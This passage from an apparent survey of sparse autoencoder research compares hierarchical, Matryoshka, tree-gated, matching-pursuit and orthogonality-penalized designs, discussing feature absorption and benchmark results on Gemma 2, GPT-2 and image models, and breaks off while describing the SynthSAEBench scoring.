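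*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies Matryoshka autoencoders to user behaviour data, but overstates how well they prevent absorption. It claims that they prevent it because later latents cannot change earlier prefixes. Later latents do not enter a shorter prefix's reconstruction, but in standard training the errors of longer prefixes still change the early latents. In the Gemma experiments, absorption was lower but still present.

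### Variants

Some variants change how the prefixes share active latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses a nested transcoder with 262,144 latents. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a sublayer's output from that sublayer's input. For each training input, the method samples a prefix length and keeps the 32 largest activations within that prefix, so latents in the prefix don't compete with later ones.

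The paper used probes to pick latents that detect particular pairs of tokens. In the nested transcoder, the example that activated a chosen latent most strongly contained the pair for 21.7% of latents, compared with 2.6% in a plain TopK transcoder. The probes were equally accurate for both transcoders, so nesting made the latents easier to recognise from their top examples without making them better detectors.

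Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the loss term that revives dead latents. The standard version trains them to reduce the error left by the full dictionary. The first prefix alone leaves a much larger error, so the full dictionary's error is a poor training target for dead latents in that prefix. Computing a separate term for each prefix improved results on their simulated data, especially at low L0.

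Another weakness is that latents are often redundant and vary between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling address this in *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They train a Matryoshka SAE, estimate how much each latent in the shortest prefix affects the model's next-token predictions, and use those estimates to choose a core of latents to carry into the next round of training. This selects latents by their effect on the model instead of their contribution to reconstruction alone, but a latent can be useful for prediction without being general.

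Zaigrajew and colleagues also call their design Matryoshka, but Grandien and colleagues explain that it nests sparsity limits instead of dictionary sizes. It doesn't force a small group of latents to work without the rest, so the argument about a missing child latent doesn't directly apply. When Grandien and colleagues tested current designs on images, they found that absorption still damaged the hierarchies, both when parent latents stopped activating and when they only weakened as their child latents became more active.

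Researchers can also get nested dictionaries without nested training, by pruning an ordinary SAE to its most important latents. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compares this approach with Matryoshka SAEs and finds that latent importance in ordinary SAEs follows a power law, so a small share of the latents accounts for much of the total importance. Pruning produces several sizes from one trained SAE, but it leaves the encoder weights of the remaining latents unchanged. A "starts with S" latent that had learned not to fire on "short" would still not fire on it after the "short" latent was pruned.

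## Autoencoders with explicit links from parent to child

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents, but researchers have to work out afterwards which latent is the parent of which. Several newer designs build these links into the SAE. In most of them, a child latent can fire only when its parent does.

### A small dictionary under each latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) starts from Park and colleagues' geometric account of hierarchy, in which a child concept's direction is its parent's direction plus a residual. The residuals of one parent's children, such as breeds of dog, lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

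Their hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) copies this arrangement. The top level is a TopK SAE, and each of its latents has a small SAE of its own with 16 or 64 sub-latents, which works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K} \left( z_j d_j + U_j\,\text{SAE}_j(V_j x) \right),$$

where $K$ is the set of active top-level latents, $V_j$ maps the input into latent $j$'s subspace and $U_j$ maps the result back. Each small SAE keeps only its strongest sub-latent. For a corgi, the "dog" latent adds the general direction and one sub-latent adds the part specific to corgis. If the "dog" latent is silent, its small SAE doesn't run at all.

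The loss is the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the reconstruction from the top level alone. Without the second term, a top-level latent might only switch on the right small SAE.

The extra level gives the SAE 262,144 sub-latents and adds less than 2% to its computation. With 16,384 top-level latents and Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, the top-level encoder needs about 38 million multiplications per input. For 32 active latents with four-dimensional subspaces, the maps into and out of the subspaces add $2 \times 32 \times 4 \times 2{,}304$, or about 0.6 million.

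Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The H-SAEs reconstructed better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. One with 64 sub-latents per parent matched a TopK SAE that needed about four times the computation. However, an H-SAE with 32 active top-level latents can also activate 32 sub-latents, which doubles its L0.

Grandien and colleagues removed this advantage in their tests on images by giving each design 64 active latents and about 6,140 latents in total. The H-SAE left 11.5% of the variance in CLIP's activations unexplained, compared with 11.0% for a TopK SAE. On DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, the H-SAE left 26.5% unexplained and the TopK SAE 20.3%. The H-SAE's better reconstruction on Gemma may therefore come from a higher L0 and extra capacity that takes little compute, rather than from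 a better match to the model's hierarchy.

On the first-letter test, the H-SAE had less absorption than the TopK SAE, and its absorption rose more slowly with width. It also activated more of the same latents for a passage and its translation. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the TopK SAE.

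Some of the learned families are easy to recognise. One "marriage" latent fires on wedding words in English, Serbian and Hindi, and has sub-latents for divorce and engagement. But a small SAE always selects a sub-latent, even when none fits, so the selected child isn't always meaningful. In an H-SAE trained on Gemma's output vocabulary, for example, the word "Queen" strongly activated a latent for "king" and selected a sub-latent for "crown", whose activation was almost zero.

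### A third level of concepts

In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) adapted the H-SAE to find concepts in image classifiers. Their classifier learns from coarse labels such as "contains fruit" and represents each labelled concept with a vector of 16 numbers. They trained their version of the H-SAE, the HiSAE, on these vectors. Its top level is meant to find narrower concepts such as "apple", and its lower level varieties such as "red apple". Together with the labelled concept, these form a three-level hierarchy.

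Each of the HiSAE's 4,096 top-level latents has 512 sub-latents, of which 16 can be active at once. Researchers could add more levels in the same way, but Hill and colleagues tested only two levels.

They built a dataset of 12,000 computer-generated kitchen images, in which apples and potatoes came in five varieties each and peppers in three. After training the HiSAE, they matched its latents to ingredient and variety labels that they had withheld from training. They trained a new classifier to predict the discovered concepts and measured its ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with the concept above a random image without it. The average was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. These averages exclude concepts without a good match, although most varieties had a good match in every run.

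Correcting the classifier's discovered concepts by hand often improved its final answers but sometimes made them worse. Hill and colleagues suspect that the worse answers came from errors or biases in the discovered labels.

These results provide little evidence about hierarchy in language models. The HiSAE can use 32 latents and hundreds of sub-latents to reconstruct a vector of 16 numbers, so sparsity constrains it much less than it constrains an SAE on a language model. The HiSAE's loss also has no separate term for the top level, so a top-level latent doesn't have to be useful without its sub-latents.

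### A forest across dictionary sizes

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) treats feature splitting as evidence of hierarchy in the language model and uses it to build a hierarchy of features. Its design, confusingly named HSAE, consists of four JumpReLU SAEs trained together on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs have 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and each reconstructs the whole activation vector with an L0 of about 50. A latent in one SAE can have a parent in the next smaller SAE, so the links form separate trees.

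For each parent $p$ with a set of children $C(p)$, the loss includes

$$\Big\lVert z_p d_p - \sum_{c \in C(p)} z_c d_c \Big\rVert_2^2,$$

which pushes the children to add the same vector as the parent. Training also replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's at random, at a rate of 5%, so that each SAE learns to work with either. Every 5,000 steps, each latent chooses the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent.

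In this design a child latent replaces its parent, whereas in the H-SAE the child adds detail to the parent. Suppose that on the word "short", a "starts with S" latent in a small SAE adds $s$ to the reconstruction, and its child in the next SAE adds $s + w$. The penalty from the constraint is then $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 1$, because the child contains detail that the parent lacks. Luo and colleagues give the constraint a weight of only 0.01 because larger weights made reconstruction worse.

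They measured absorption separately in each SAE, using SAEBench's fractional score. The table converts their results so that lower absorption is better.

| Latents | Absorption, linked SAEs | Absorption, separate SAEs | Variance explained, linked | Variance explained, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| 4,096 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| 8,192 | 0.049 | 0.099 | 68.5% | 68.4% |
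| 16,384 | 0.078 | 0.156 | 71.0% | 71.2% |

Linking the SAEs halved absorption in the two largest dictionaries and barely worsened reconstruction. Luo and colleagues didn't design the method to reduce absorption, and they don't establish why it does.

One possible reason is their loss. Suppose the larger SAE has both a "starts with S" latent and a "short" latent, and the "short" latent absorbs $s$. If the two latents have different parents, the parent of "starts with S" still adds $s$ on the word "short" while its children add nothing, and the constraint penalizes the difference. If they share a parent, the children's contributions add up to $s + w$ with or without absorption, so the constraint has no effect.

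The HSAE has no gate, so a child can fire while its parent is inactive. On average, parents were active for 77% of their children's firings, compared with 66% for links drawn afterwards between separately trained SAEs. On layer 18 of another model, Qwen3 4B, the figures were 35% and 31%, so most child firings there happened without the parent.

Luo and colleagues also counted mismatches between parents and children, where a parent should be active exactly when at least one of its children is. The average was 21.3 with their standard settings and 36.1 with separate SAEs. It rose from 21.3 to 24.2 when they fixed the links early in training, to 24.0 when they required every latent to have a parent, and to 22.8 when they allowed at most two children per parent. Flexible links therefore suit this design better, though this measure is close to what the constraint trains for.

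Another language model, Qwen3-Max, judged whether 5,000 of the linked pairs looked like parent and child, and it accepted more of them than of the pairs from separate SAEs. But the prompt allowed either latent to be the parent, so a pair linked in the wrong direction would also have passed.

### The Tree SAE

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues keeps the whole tree in one dictionary. It divides the latents into layers, which are levels of the tree and have nothing to do with the language model's layers. Each latent has one parent, which can be any latent in an earlier layer or an imaginary root that is always active. If latent $i$ has parent $p(i)$, its gated activation is

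$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } p(i) \text{ is the root or } z_{p(i)}^* > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rule uses the parent's gated activation, so a latent deep in the tree can fire only if all its ancestors do.

With $L$ layers, and $\hat{x}_t$ as the contribution of layer $t$, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\lVert x - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t \Big\rVert_2^2.$$

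This is the Matryoshka loss with the tree's layers as the groups. Training also includes a term that revives dead latents.

The gate prevents complete absorption. If the "short" latent is a child of the "starts with S" latent, an inactive parent would deactivate the child too, leaving nothing to reconstruct the word. The gate still allows partial absorption, since any parent activation above zero opens it, but the loss discourages this because a weakly firing parent raises the error of the earlier layers. A Matryoshka SAE can lose this protection when parent and child fall in the same group, but linked latents in a Tree SAE are always in different layers.

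However, "short" can have only one parent. If the tree places it under "adjective", the "short" latent can still absorb "starts with S". The loss discourages this absorption if the "starts with S" latent is in an earlier layer, but not if both latents are in the same layer.

Cao and colleagues also argue that the loss makes parents relevant to their children. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the cosine similarities of the parent and child decoder directions with the child concept, and suppose the two decoder directions are at right angles. With the best activations, the loss on that concept is

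$$1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2$$

for an ordinary SAE and

$$2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$$

for a two-layer Tree SAE. An ordinary SAE can reach zero with $S_c = 1$ and $S_p = 0$, where the parent has nothing to do with the concept. The Tree SAE's loss is 1 at that point and falls as the parent aligns with the concept.

The Tree SAE's loss is lowest at $S_p = 1$, though, where the parent represents the child concept by itself and the child latent is unnecessary. A real parent also has to help represent its other children's concepts, which should keep it more general. But the proof covers only one concept at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that every link in a trained tree makes sense. Two of the false parents discussed earlier, the dense latent 3098 and the time-words latent 1343, come from trained Tree SAEs.

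### Reassigning dead children

A gate can leave many latents dead, because a child whose parent rarely fires receives little training. Cao and colleagues therefore revise the tree during training, at first every 3,000 steps and later less often. Each candidate parent has a capacity $C_p$, the total training loss on the inputs where it fires. If the parent has $k_p$ children, each child's share is $C_p/k_p$. The method chooses the number of children for each parent so that the smallest share is as large as possible.

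A simple procedure finds the best allocation by giving out children one at a time, each to the parent that would then offer the highest payoff. Suppose there are five children for three parents:

| Parent | Capacity | Payoff with 1 child | With 2 | With 3 | With 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |

The five highest payoffs are 12, 7, 6, 4 and 3.5, so A should have three children, B two and C none. Moving one of B's children to C would lower the smallest payoff from 3.5 to 3.

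Only dead children move, meaning those that haven't fired for 10 million tokens. Suppose A has two live children, B has one, and C has one live and one dead. The dead child moves to A, the first parent below its target. C keeps its live child, and B stays one child below its target until another child dies.

Parents must fire at least once every 50,000 tokens to receive children. Halfway through training, latents that are still dead move to the root, where they can fire freely.

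In a four-layer test at an L0 of 32, reassignment almost eliminated dead latents after 40,000 steps. Without it, 8% of the latents in the third layer stayed dead.

The procedure reassigns children based on how much error a parent leaves, without comparing the parent's concept with the child's. A latent that fires on many inputs tends to accumulate a lot of loss and so receive many children, whether or not it represents anything coherent. Each reassigned child must then learn to represent something useful within the inputs on which its new parent fires.

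### Results on GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values of 32, 48, 64 and 80. Their two-layer trees had 6,144 latents in the first layer and 18,432 in the second, and their four-layer trees had 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752. They compared these with TopK SAEs and with Matryoshka SAEs that had the same number of levels and similar sparsity at each level. They also tested matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time.

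Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had much less first-letter absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs, and did not differ much from each other. A Matryoshka SAE with these groups is close to a Tree SAE without the gate, so most of the improvement probably comes from the loss they share. Tree SAEs did slightly worse than Matryoshka SAEs on feature composition, measured by the similarity of decoder directions.

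The Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, splitting and composition at 6,144 latents, but the two designs performed about equally on all three at 49,152 latents.

The Tree SAEs explained more variance than both TopK and Matryoshka SAEs and preserved more of GPT-2's ability to predict the next token. Only the matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed better, and they had the worst absorption and splitting.

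The hierarchy score is the share of parent-child pairs that satisfy both activation coverage and the reconstruction condition. For each SAE, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more active half of the dictionary and found their children by masked cosine similarity. For Tree SAEs, they also found children using the stored links. Tree SAEs scored far above the other designs with either method, and slightly higher with the stored links.

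Stored links automatically meet the coverage condition of this score because of the gate. The reconstruction condition is more informative, since the gate doesn't guarantee it. The score therefore supports the claim that the Tree SAE learns related pairs more often, but its definition of hierarchy comes from the same paper that introduced the design.

Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that the children cover different cases. Low overlap is expected anyway, because a two-layer tree with an L0 of 32 activates only about six of its 18,432 second-layer latents on each input.

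Cao and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations. First, Tree SAEs still have many more dead latents than other designs. The reassignment test gave a good result, but it applied the reviving term to every layer. The main experiments applied the term only to the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Cao and colleagues suggest a softer gate to address this. Second, the trees still contain pairs that fail the reconstruction condition.

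### What the designs fix in advance

| | Muchane and colleagues | Hill and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of latents | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 or 4 |
| Children per parent | 16 or 64 | 512 | Varies | Varies |
| Basis for links | Fixed before training | Fixed before training | Similar encoder directions | Training loss |
| Parents per child | 1 | 1 | At most 1 | 1, or the root |
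| Gate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Researchers choose the number of levels in every design, so a tree with four levels isn't evidence that the language model has four levels of generality. The number of children is informative only in designs where it can vary, and in the Tree SAE it depends partly on where the error was.

A fixed layout also assigns latents as children whether or not they suit the role. In the image tests of Grandien and colleagues, the H-SAE had 361 parents with 16 children each, 5,776 in total. When the researchers looked for a hierarchy in a TopK SAE of the same size, they found only about 1,900 latents at the second level. They suggest that the H-SAE's rigid structure doesn't fit the features an SAE naturally learns.

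None of the designs can give a latent two parents, so a latent for "short" can't be a child of both "starts with S" and "adjective". The H-SAE, the HSAE and the Tree SAE could each learn two "short" latents instead, one under each parent, but these would be duplicates.

### Coverage guaranteed by design

When a gate turns off every child whose parent is inactive, activation coverage is 1 for every link whose child ever fires, even if children were assigned to parents at random before training. Perfect coverage in an H-SAE or a Tree SAE is therefore no evidence that the tree is real. The HSAE's 77% is more informative because it could have been lower, although training encouraged high coverage.

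The gate also passes a parent's mistakes down the tree. If a "starts with S" latent misses "short", its "short" child can't fire there either. If a latent had three ancestors that each independently missed 10% of the relevant inputs, all three would be active on only about 73% of them, so the latent could fire on at most that share.

A researcher could remove the gate after training and count how often the child would have fired without its parent. High coverage would then be meaningful. Low coverage would be hard to interpret because the gate blocks the child during training whenever the parent is inactive, so training does not teach the child's encoder to stay inactive on those inputs.

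Grandien and colleagues instead checked whether children were more specific than their parents. For each latent, they measured how similar the images that activated it were, giving more weight to stronger activations, and treated higher similarity as a sign of a more specific concept. In ImageNet's own class hierarchy, the child was more specific in 94% of links, compared with the 50% that random scores would give. The figure was close to zero in the H-SAE, even though its parents and children consistently fired together.

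In one example, an H-SAE parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images that most strongly activated one child had no visible theme. Grandien and colleagues regard this mainly as a problem with the quality of the child latents. The strength of a parent's activation also had little relation to the strength of its children's, which is expected if the gate stops complete absorption but allows partial absorption.

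These tests used image models and a small H-SAE, so the children in the much larger H-SAEs trained on Gemma may be more meaningful. The published examples from Gemma, such as "marriage" and "divorce", suggest that at least some are, but Muchane and colleagues did not measure how many.

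## Step-by-step encoders and penalties against absorption

Matryoshka and tree-shaped SAEs arrange their latents in levels. Several other designs keep the dictionary flat and change how the encoder picks latents or what the loss penalizes.

### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder reads every latent from the same activation vector in a single pass. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced this pass with matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm. Their matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) keeps track of a residual $r$, the part of the activation vector that it hasn't yet explained. At each step, it picks the latent $j$ whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the residual, uses that inner product as the activation, and subtracts the latent's contribution:

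$$z_j = d_j^\top r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - z_j d_j.$$

It stops when the residual is small enough or after a set number of steps.

In the "short" example, suppose the parent is slightly stronger than the child, so that $x = 1.2s + w$, and the dictionary has one latent for $s$ and one for $w$. In the first step their readings are 1.2 and 1, so the encoder picks the parent latent and subtracts $1.2s$, which leaves a residual of $w$. In the second step the readings are 0 and 1, so it picks the child latent. Nothing is then left of the residual, and both latents have fired at the correct strength.

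If $d_j$ has length 1, the new residual is at right angles to the latent just picked, because $d_j^\top(r - z_j d_j) = z_j - z_j = 0$. Each step also lowers the squared error by $z_j^2$, so extra steps never make the reconstruction worse. TopK SAEs lack this guarantee, and in a small language model trained on TinyStories, their error rose sharply when more latents fired than in training.

Costa and colleagues designed the encoder for features with a property they call conditional orthogonality. If each feature $i$ has a level $\ell(i)$ in the hierarchy, the property is

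$$d_i^\top d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j).$$

In a conditionally orthogonal dictionary, "apple" and "pear" may overlap each other but not "fruit". The child latent therefore stores only the specific part, and the parent latent must fire too, whereas in the geometric definition of a child concept, the child direction contains the parent direction. Matching pursuit doesn't guarantee a conditionally orthogonal dictionary, because the proof concerns the residual, and the next latent picked can still overlap the previous one.

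The artificial data had 11 parent features, three of which had three children each, with strengths that varied around 1.5. In ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, the correct latents fired, but parent latents fired too weakly when a child was present. Matryoshka SAEs failed in some runs, and in others they avoided absorption but gave siblings negative components of one another, as in Nabeshima's experiment. The MP-SAE recovered every direction and activation. It still did so when features on the same level had a similarity of 0.3, but only partly succeeded at 0.6. At 0.9 it separated the levels but lost the similarities within them.

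On four image models, MP-SAEs also reconstructed better than standard SAEs at the same sparsity. When Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's vectors for both images and captions, many MP-SAE latents responded to both, while standard SAEs mostly learned separate latents for each. Both properties are useful, but neither experiment tested for absorption.

### More absorption in language models

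MP-SAEs did poorly in later tests on language models. In the GPT-2 comparison by Cao and colleagues, they had the most absorption and splitting. Their decoder directions were also more alike than those of TopK SAEs, and another language model had more trouble describing what their latents meant.

Chanin found the same problem on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, in the post *Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. The SAEs had about 32,000 latents and an L0 of about 85 or 265. At both L0 values, MP-SAEs reconstructed best and Matryoshka SAEs worst. On SAEBench's absorption test, MP-SAEs scored much worse than BatchTopK, and Matryoshka SAEs did best. Sparse probes with one or 16 latents, on more than 140 datasets, also performed worse on MP-SAEs. Chanin calls this a non-rigorous comparison of a few SAEs, but the findings agree with the GPT-2 result.

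Training was slow too, because each step takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder. MP-SAEs without a fixed number of steps took about a day to train, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE. A version with exactly 85 steps trained more than three times as fast as the other MP-SAEs and reconstructed slightly better.

Chanin suspects that a more flexible encoder is better at absorption, and the "short" example supports this. Suppose the dictionary has a parent latent $s$ and a child latent that has absorbed it, $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$. On $x = s + w$, their readings are 1 and 1.41. A step-by-step encoder picks the child latent first, subtracts the whole of $s + w$, and stops, so the parent latent never fires.

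MP-SAEs have tied weights, meaning they use the decoder directions for encoding too. In an ordinary SAE, tying discourages absorption because the parent latent would still fire on "short" and add $s$ a second time. Matching pursuit picks whichever latent fits best, and a latent that has absorbed its parent often fits better than the parent does. Once that latent is picked, $s$ is removed from the residual before the parent can fire, so $s$ is not added twice and tying no longer discourages absorption.

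The artificial data may have hidden this weakness. The encoder could continue there until the residual's length fell below 0.05, so saving a step brought little benefit. Absorption was also inaccurate because the features varied in strength. On $1.2s + w$, the absorbed dictionary leaves an error of length 0.1 after two steps, while the clean one leaves none. On a language model, the encoder stops with more left unexplained, so a latent that explains more in one step is more useful.

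Costa and colleagues also found that the latent directions in an MP-SAE overlapped more overall than those in standard SAEs, while the directions of latents that fired together overlapped less. They interpret this as conditional orthogonality. But absorption would produce the same pattern, since $s$ and $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$ have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and don't fire together on "short".

Other multi-step encoders may have a similar problem. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin describes an encoder that the AI model Claude adapted from LISTA, a 2010 algorithm. The encoder first estimates all the latents, then corrects them together using the remaining error. On artificial data, a few corrections helped, but more than three corrections made the latents match the true features less well, even though reconstruction improved. Results on language models were mixed.

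### Pushing decoder directions apart

An absorbing latent contains its parent's direction, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalize similar decoder directions. They add the following term to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE, with a weight of 0.25:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ort}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{j \in C(i),\, j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents and $C(i)$ is the group that contains latent $i$. Comparing all 65,536 latents with one another would take a lot of compute, so each training step divides them at random into eight groups and finds each latent's nearest neighbour within its group. Any two latents are in the same group about once in eight steps.

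On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 70, OrtSAE had 65% less absorption and 15% less composition than the comparison SAEs without the penalty. It explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK and about 2% more than Matryoshka SAEs. Its effect on the model's predictions was nearly the same as BatchTopK's. The average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than in BatchTopK, which is expected because the penalty trains the SAE to reduce this similarity.

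The penalty need not penalize legitimate children, even though a child concept should resemble its parent, if the parent latent fires too. The child latent for "short" then needs only $w$, which is at right angles to $s$, so the squared similarity is 0. After full absorption it would be 0.5. Cao and colleagues measured parent and child decoders for pairs with perfect activation coverage and found an average similarity of 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Squared, both are below 0.004. These figures may understate the overlap between true parents and children, because unrelated pairs can also have perfect coverage.

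Siblings and unrelated concepts are at greater risk. If a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. A latent for each day would incur a penalty of 0.39 before weighting, although none has absorbed anything. The "cat" and "happy" directions from the earlier example have a similarity of 0.71 and would incur a larger penalty. Training could lower the penalty by moving these latents away from the model's directions, but this would make reconstruction somewhat worse.

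The penalty could also miss real absorption. Latent 1085, which supplies "starts with S" on the word "short", has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe. If its similarity to the parent latent's decoder is about the same, its square is only about 0.014, and some other latent may well be its nearest neighbour. So it is unclear how OrtSAE reduces first-letter absorption as much as it does.

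*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalizes the sum of the squared inner products of all pairs of decoder directions in a TopK SAE, including the many small overlaps that OrtSAE ignores. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more latents than dimensions, so a strong penalty of this kind is more likely to distort legitimate directions.

### Charging some latents less

Li and Ren (2025), in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, vary the price of sparsity instead. Their SAE divides the latents into five groups and halves the sparsity coefficient from one group to the next:

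$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\text{base}} \times 0.5^k.$$

The sparsity part of the loss is the sum of the groups' penalties, each multiplied by its own $\lambda_k$. This is meant to penalize broad latents less for firing than specific ones.

How much this helps depends on where the parent and child end up. With an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length 1, the family of SAEs from the absorption proof costs

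$$\lambda_p(1 - \delta) + \lambda_c\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

when both features are present, where $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_c$ are the parent's and child's coefficients. If the parent is one group cheaper than the child, the cost is lowest at $\delta \approx 0.58$, so the parent latent still fires at 0.42. If it is four groups cheaper, the parent latent fires at 0.94. But if both are in the same group, or the parent is in a more expensive one, full absorption is still cheapest. Training has a reason to put general latents in cheap groups, because they fire often, but the penalty doesn't require it.

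A legitimate child feature incurs a larger L1 penalty because of the group it is in, not because it resembles its parent. The larger penalty also shrinks its activations more.

In their abstract, Li and Ren claim less absorption with state-of-the-art reconstruction but give no figures. They also treat negative correlations between groups as confirmation of a hierarchy. This argument is doubtful if the correlations are between activations, because a parent and child that fire when they should are positively correlated, and absorption makes the correlation negative.

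### Scoring latents across a batch

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, trace both splitting and absorption to the practice of judging sparsity one input at a time. On the word "short" alone, one latent is cheaper than two, and the cost doesn't reflect which latent represents "starts with S" on other words. Their penalty is meant to make an SAE use the same latent for a concept throughout a batch:

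$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\left(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2\right).$$

Here $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations on every input in the batch, $j(i)$ is the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and $\rho_i$ is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero.

For example, at the frequencies used in the four-feature experiment, the parent appears alone on 20 inputs in a batch of 100 and with the child on 5, always at strength 1.

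| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations (L1 penalty) | 30 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two norms | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Squared decoder similarity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Similarity × norms | 0 | 3.8 |

As Jin and colleagues argue, the L1 penalty favours absorption and the norms favour separate latents. But the norms differ by only about 5%, while the squared similarity goes from 0 to 0.5. Most of the pressure against absorption in this example therefore comes from the push to separate decoder directions, as in OrtSAE. C2R differs from OrtSAE mainly in pushing harder on latents that fire often or strongly.

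Jin and colleagues also offer a conditional guarantee. If $A$ is the sum of the parent's squared strengths where it appears alone, and $B$ is the same sum for the child, the norms rise with further absorption only when

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}}.$$

In the example, the threshold is 1/3, and below it the norms favour slightly more absorption. The condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs the researchers checked in Gemma. The median ratio $A/B$ was about 82, which gives a threshold of 0.10. When the condition holds, this part of the penalty opposes further absorption, but the limit on active latents still rewards it, so the total loss may not favour the clean solution.

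The main experiments used 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives averages over five training runs at an L0 of 100. The output score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect.

| Design | Absorption | Latents per letter | Similarity to nearest latent | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
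| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

C2R reduced absorption by about two-thirds without lowering the output score. Its advantage over OrtSAE is within the uncertainty of the five runs. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, and their reconstruction was only slightly worse by this measure. The order was the same on Llama 3 8B, where absorption was 0.147 for BatchTopK, 0.098 for OrtSAE, 0.041 for C2R and 0.035 for Matryoshka. On Qwen3 8B, C2R had the least absorption, but even BatchTopK's rate was below 0.01.

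These results also suggest that decoder similarity is a poor guide to absorption. Matryoshka latents were almost twice as similar to their nearest neighbours as OrtSAE's, but had less than half the absorption. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026 even though the average similarity rose to 0.57. The output score also dropped to 0.944.

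C2R penalizes legitimate child features under the same conditions as OrtSAE does. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned. They set the penalty's weight to 5. Doubling it cut absorption further, from 0.059 to 0.043 in a single run, but lowered the output score from 0.963 to 0.952.

They also argue that a uniform penalty like OrtSAE's can disrupt rare latents before they have learned a concept, whereas C2R applies a weaker penalty to pairs that seldom fire. The share of dead latents is consistent with this, at 4.6% for OrtSAE, 0.9% for C2R and 0.06% for BatchTopK.

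## Which designs recover known features, and how far benchmarks can be trusted

Researchers use indirect scores to rank SAE designs on Gemma and GPT-2, because nobody knows which features those models represent. On artificial data, they can compare each latent with the features that generated the data. Most such tests have used only a few features, like the experiments with four or twelve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to run the same kind of test with thousands of features.

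### An artificial model with 128 trees

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features, each with a known direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The directions start out random, and a short optimization reduces their overlap. On average, a feature still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. To make an activation vector, the program selects which features are present, gives each a strength and adds up their directions. An average input contains 34 features.

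Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees and the other 5,504 belong to none. Each tree has 85 features: a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can be present only when its parent is, and it gets stronger as its parent does. Siblings are never present together, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

The benchmark has two main scores. For directions, it pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the similarities:

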